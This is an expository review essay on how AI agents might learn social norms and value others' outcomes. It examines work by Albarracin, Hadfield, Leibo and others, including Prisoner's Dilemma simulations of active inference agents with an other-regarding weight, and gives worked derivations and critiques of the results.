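Constant and his co-authors suggest that an agent could learn its preferences from how often people do things. For example, they think pedestrians at a red light with no traffic tend to cross in France and wait in Germany. Learning this way would let a self-driving car fit local custom, but it could also entrench a bad custom. Where most drivers speed, the car would learn to speed, and later cars would learn from its example. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (2022), Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues had already simulated the echo chambers that can entrench a group's beliefs in a similar way.

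Members of a group also have unequal influence over its norms. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, treat social power largely as control of attention. People who already have attention can spread their preferred scripts, which brings them more attention and more people to carry out their plans. Simple stories spread well because they reduce uncertainty with little effort. The paper's example is the belief that deporting immigrants would solve every social and economic problem of a large country.

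They distinguish scripts whose followers are relatively aware of the implications from coercive scripts, which draw people into a narrative that doesn't benefit them. They add that many scripts are both. Awareness is a weak safeguard, however, because people can understand a norm without having a say in it. For example, a tenant may fully understand an unfair lease and sign it because there is nowhere else to live.

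### Two other accounts that start from society

In *Alignment is social* (2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that AI should align with a society's changing norms and the institutions that settle them. She objects to training a model on a fixed document, because courts or some other process must decide what a constitution's general terms require in a new case. She wants agents to have normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. *Reading the Room* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

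This is close to Albarracin's work on scripts, in which agents also infer norms from their surroundings. But Hadfield wants agents to attend especially to what people punish, because punishment sustains the rules. Her lab was testing whether language model agents work out a group's rules more easily when a prompt tells them to attend to punishment. The tests included "silly rules", whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

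Hadfield calls this addition a normative module, as Constant and his co-authors call theirs. Their module has the answer to one conflict between rules built in, whereas hers is meant to help an agent find the rules of any group. The simulated car treats honking only as something to avoid. Hadfield's agent would also treat it as evidence of the group's rules, and could discover that drivers don't honk at someone making way for an ambulance.

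Hadfield's approach handles bad institutions less well. When an audience member worried that institutions run partly by AI could drift away from human interests, she replied that agents can align with human institutions without taking part in them. She also proposed using citizen juries in alignment. But in a society that punishes people for sheltering a persecuted minority, a normatively competent agent would correctly learn that the society considers this unacceptable. Her account explains how the agent could know this, but gives it no reason to refuse to comply.

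*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) also makes social approval and disapproval central. The two accounts are not independent, since Leibo and Hadfield taught a tutorial together in 2024, *Cross-disciplinary insights into alignment in humans and machines*. Leibo and his co-authors model a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture. The person decides what to do by working out what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation.

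In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. But if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana, even though no modeller has assigned a value to Bob's request.

Leibo and colleagues describe active inference as consistent with their theory and cite Albarracin's 2022 simulation among its applications. In both approaches, agents infer the context and then do what they expect people to do in it. The approaches differ in where preferences come from. The designers of the simulated car chose them by hand, while Leibo and his co-authors let them emerge from culture and experience.

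This avoids a hand-written table, but someone still chooses which culture the model learns from. The authors point out that a model trained only on text from 1950 would learn very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. Such a model would also be harder to audit than a table, because many of its norms would be stored in the network's weights and hard to put into words.

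They accept that norms need not be fair or efficient, and that harmful ones can last a long time. Changing an established norm generally takes collective action. They cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of the group. While the minority is smaller than that, an AI agent that did whatever agents like it usually do would strengthen the existing convention, even a harmful one.

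## What happens when agents value each other's outcomes

An agent can follow norms without giving any weight to how others fare, as the simulated car did. In their 2026 empathy paper, Albarracin and colleagues distinguish predicting what someone will do from caring what happens to them, since the word "empathy" often covers both. In their model, caring means only that the partner's outcomes count directly in the agent's decision, which doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

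### The game and the rule

The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation between parties tempted to cheat. In every round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 points each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

An agent that cares only about its own points does better by defecting in a given round, whatever its partner does. But two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

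Each agent scores its options with the rule

G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

G_self is the agent's own expected free energy, and G_other is its estimate of the partner's. The other-regarding weight, λ, runs from 0, where only the agent's own outcomes count, to 1, where only the partner's do. In these simulations, G_self and G_other are expected points with the sign reversed.

A separate module predicts the partner's moves using many candidate descriptions of the partner. The descriptions differ in how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it chooses and how large its own λ is. After each round, the module gives more weight to the descriptions that predicted the partner's move well. While their predictions still differ, the agent relies more on the simpler assumption that the partner pursues its own points.

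Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q. By cooperating, it can expect 3q points for itself, and by defecting 5q + (1 − q), so cooperating costs it q + 1 points. The partner can expect 3q + 5(1 − q) points if the agent cooperates and 1 − q if it defects, a gain of 4 − q. With the weights included, cooperating beats defecting by

λ(4 − q) − (1 − λ)(q + 1) = 5λ − q − 1

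The agent therefore favours cooperation once λ exceeds (q + 1)/5. That threshold is 0.4 against a partner certain to cooperate, but only 0.2 against one certain to defect. When the agent helps a defector, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 4, whereas when it helps a cooperator, it loses 2 and the cooperator gains 3. The rule thus reverses reciprocity by making the agent readier to help a defector than a cooperator. At λ = 0.6, cooperation scores at least 1 point more than defection, whatever the agent expects its partner to do.

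### When both agents care

Albarracin and colleagues ran pairs of agents with the same λ for 100 rounds, 20 times at each setting. The agents looked one move ahead and learned about each other as they played. The middle column below gives the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated.

| Shared λ | Simulated mutual cooperation | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.250 |
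| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

The last column isn't from the paper. It assumes that each agent cooperates with probability p, correctly expects its partner to do the same, and chooses by softmax at the paper's usual precision of 4. Then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(5λ − p − 1)))

and both cooperate in p² of the rounds. The estimates come close to the simulated results, especially at higher λ. The simulation therefore confirms that the rule works as designed, but it provides little evidence about empathy beyond what the rule and the payoffs already imply.

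Pairs with high λ also return quickly to cooperation after a stray defection, which the paper likens to apology and forgiveness. That comparison is generous, because above λ = 0.4 an agent scores better by cooperating whatever it expects its partner to do next. A defection therefore gives it no reason to stop, and it would cooperate just as readily with a partner who never cooperated again.

The researchers also tried negative weights, which make agents value each other's losses. Pairs of these agents defected in every round, and purely selfish pairs did so in 99.9% of rounds, so an observer of this game could hardly tell the two kinds of pair apart.

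### When only one agent cares

Over 25 runs against a selfish partner, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 fewer points per round. If both had defected, each would have earned 1 point per round, so the caring agent's cooperation lost it about 1 point per round and gained its partner about 4.

Better prediction doesn't help. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the λ = 0.6 agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. It earned nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round. The agent cooperated in 97–100% of rounds against every fixed strategy the researchers tried. Only tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, produced a good result for both sides, with each earning 2.98 points.

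At λ = 0.6, the agent scores being exploited at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation. At any higher λ, it prefers being exploited to mutual cooperation, even though the pair then earns 5 points in total instead of 6. The rule weights the two agents' totals but has no term for fairness, so exploitation itself doesn't lower the score.

The paper warns that a selfish agent that predicts others well could manipulate them. This is a reasonable worry, but the experiment doesn't show that prediction makes exploitation worse. Selfish agents beat the caring agent by 4.99 points a round whether or not they learned about their partner. Defecting was enough, so the game left no room for skilled manipulation.

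### How far prediction gets without concern

An agent can behave considerately just by predicting what another agent will do, when their interests barely conflict. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) placed two agents, red and purple, on a grid of nine squares. Albarracin was not an author, though four of the five authors had worked with her on belief sharing. Red keeps its own beliefs separate from its estimate of purple's beliefs. To plan, it predicts what purple will probably do, then uses that prediction to score its own moves by its own preferences alone.

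In one task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places. Without theory of mind, both headed through the centre, collided and got stuck permanently. With it, the red agent predicted the purple agent's route and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. Without theory of mind, both went for it and one got nothing. With it, the red agent searched elsewhere, and both ate.

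Red helped purple in each case, but only because getting stuck or arriving second would have been bad for red. Pitliya and colleagues told red what purple's goals were, tested no tasks in which the agents' goals directly conflicted, and reported no statistics across repeated runs.

The Prisoner's Dilemma does set the agents' interests against each other. Albarracin and colleagues compared three types of agent in it:

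- Selfish agents had λ = 0 and didn't learn about their partner.
- Predicting agents also had λ = 0 but did learn.
- Caring agents had λ = 0.6 and learned in the same way.

Two selfish agents never cooperated with each other, and neither did two predicting agents. Two caring agents both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The paper concludes that prediction and concern are separate, and that cooperation depends mainly on concern.

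The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second depends on how far ahead the agents look. In this comparison they considered only the current round, where an agent with λ = 0 always scores cooperation q + 1 points below defection. That deficit is between 1 and 2 points whatever the agent predicts its partner will do, so the payoffs guaranteed the result.

Looking further ahead increased cooperation when the partner reciprocated. At λ = 0.3, an agent facing tit-for-tat cooperated in 47.0% of rounds when it looked one move ahead and 94.7% when it looked two ahead. Suppose the agent knows that tit-for-tat will cooperate now and copy it next time. With the partner's points included, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, defecting on a cooperator 3.5, and cooperating with a defector 1.5. Over one round, defecting is worth 0.5 more than cooperating. Over two, cooperating and then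 defecting is worth 6.5, while defecting first is worth at most 5. The best plan therefore ends with defection, but the agent replans every round and keeps postponing it.

Foresight slightly reduced cooperation in pairs with equal λ near the threshold. At λ = 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 0.53 to 0.48 when one agent looked two moves ahead. Neither agent's next move depended much on the other's last move, so cooperating now did little to encourage cooperation later.

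Entirely selfish agents can cooperate too. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) tested active inference agents that valued only their own outcomes, using the same payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, agents planning one step ahead never achieved mutual cooperation, but those planning three or more steps ahead did so in 86–96% of rounds. Against copies of themselves, the agents mutually cooperated in 92–99% of rounds, even when planning a single step, probably because two agents that often made the same move learned to expect the same move from each other.

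These figures are for games without mistakes. Mahadew and Shock then made some moves flip at random, so that an agent might defect by accident. The agents knew how often mistakes occurred and could infer that a defection was unintended, but mutual cooperation between copies still fell to about 80% when 5% of moves flipped, and to 25% when 15% did. Each agent retaliated against what it took to be hostility, which gave the other a reason to retaliate. An agent with λ = 0.6 would avoid this cycle because it keeps choosing cooperation whatever it expects the other to do, but this also leaves it open to exploitation.

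Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest might explain some of the cooperation they attribute to λ. The difference matters because an agent that cooperates for future favours may stop when no more are coming. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes testing AI models by varying whether they have repeated interactions, reputations or ways to communicate. A model that still cooperates without any of these is less likely to be doing so for later gain.

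### What active inference adds

An economist could derive the formula 5λ − q − 1 without active inference, from a utility function that gives weight to another person's payoff. In these runs, active inference adds an information term, which makes a move more attractive if the agent expects the response to reveal its partner's λ.

Albarracin and colleagues grant that any system should show the same split if it keeps its model of the partner separate from the weight it gives the partner's outcomes. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) draws the same distinction in reinforcement learning, between estimating another agent's reward and deciding how to use the estimate. Albarracin and colleagues reply that active inference expresses the agent's preferences, the partner's welfare and the value of information in a single measure, expected free energy, while designers would need to add concern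 and curiosity separately to another kind of agent.

The reply works better for curiosity than for concern for others. Expected free energy (G) includes the value of information, but the theory doesn't require an agent to add anyone else's G to its own. The researchers chose to add it and chose λ, as a reinforcement learning designer would. Measuring information and points in a common unit also doesn't determine how much one should count relative to the other. Doubling every payoff would leave the players with the same dilemma but halve the importance of information relative to points.

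There is some evidence that the information term is useful. Mahadew and Shock's agents that inferred intentions reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in 70% of rounds when a tenth of moves flipped. When the information term was removed, their agents did so in no more than 20% of rounds once moves could flip. The empathy paper has no equivalent test. Its agents gain the information term when they start learning about their partner, so comparing agents with and without learning can't separate the two effects.

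In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a robot shares a human's reward function by definition but has to infer what it is. The empathic agent, by contrast, is given the number of points each outcome earns its partner and has to learn only how the partner behaves. Its designers decide how much it cares about the partner's outcomes. For an AI assistant, finding out what would be good for someone may well be the harder task, and the empathy paper doesn't address it.

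In *NAEL*, Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) propose an ethical logic in which an agent first rules out actions that break its norms, then picks the one with the lowest expected free energy summed over all agents and the environment. For two agents, that sum weights both equally, as λ = 0.5 does. They illustrate the logic only with a worked example about sharing water in a drought and report no simulation results.

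### Proposed remedies

All the empathy results come from two agents playing one game, with a λ that the researchers set by hand and kept fixed during play. The agents shared the same basic design and saw every move without error. No human took part. The researchers suggest next testing worlds where agents choose their partners, then tasks that require communication, and eventually games between people and AI systems.

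Their main remedy for exploitation is a λ that adapts to the partner. If λ fell below 0.2 when a partner kept defecting, the agent would start to favour defection too. They also say their group is working on a version in which λ depends on the agent's own resources, though the group doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026. That would be a different safeguard, because an agent short of resources might stop caring about a partner who had done nothing wrong.

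*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026), the closest follow-up, instead gives an agent a separate level of confidence for each partner. Shah had also worked on the empathy paper. In the simulation, the agent could invest points with four partners. A partner who cooperated returned one and a half times the investment, and one who defected returned nothing. The agent's confidence level for a partner rose when that partner behaved as predicted, so a partner who reliably defected could earn as much confidence as one who reliably cooperated.

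This confidence set the agent's precision, or how firmly it acted on its beliefs about a partner. The agent valued only its own payoff, however confident it was. Shah and Pashea also found that confidence built up in the past could keep shaping behaviour after a partner suddenly changed. An agent with an adaptive λ might likewise keep trusting a partner for some time after a betrayal.

An agent that cares only about those who care back could withdraw from someone it has misjudged, or from someone too ill or too young to return a favour. Albarracin and colleagues recognise that adjusting λ wouldn't by itself make an agent well disposed towards others. They suggest that agents may also require something like social needs, which they could satisfy only if their partners did well.

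Reputation would change the incentives instead. The simulated agents' histories are private, so a defector loses only its current partner's goodwill. If third parties could see past behaviour, the authors expect cooperation to require a lower λ. They leave open whether reputation would replace concern or work best alongside it.

For larger groups, they propose applying λ to the average of the other agents' G:

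G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λ × (average G_other)

Averaging reduces an agent's concern for each individual. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.6 can gain 1 point by making someone else lose 6. With a single partner, the gain counts for 0.4 and the harm for 3.6, so the agent refuses. In a group with ten others, harm to one of them counts for a tenth as much, 0.36, so the agent goes ahead.
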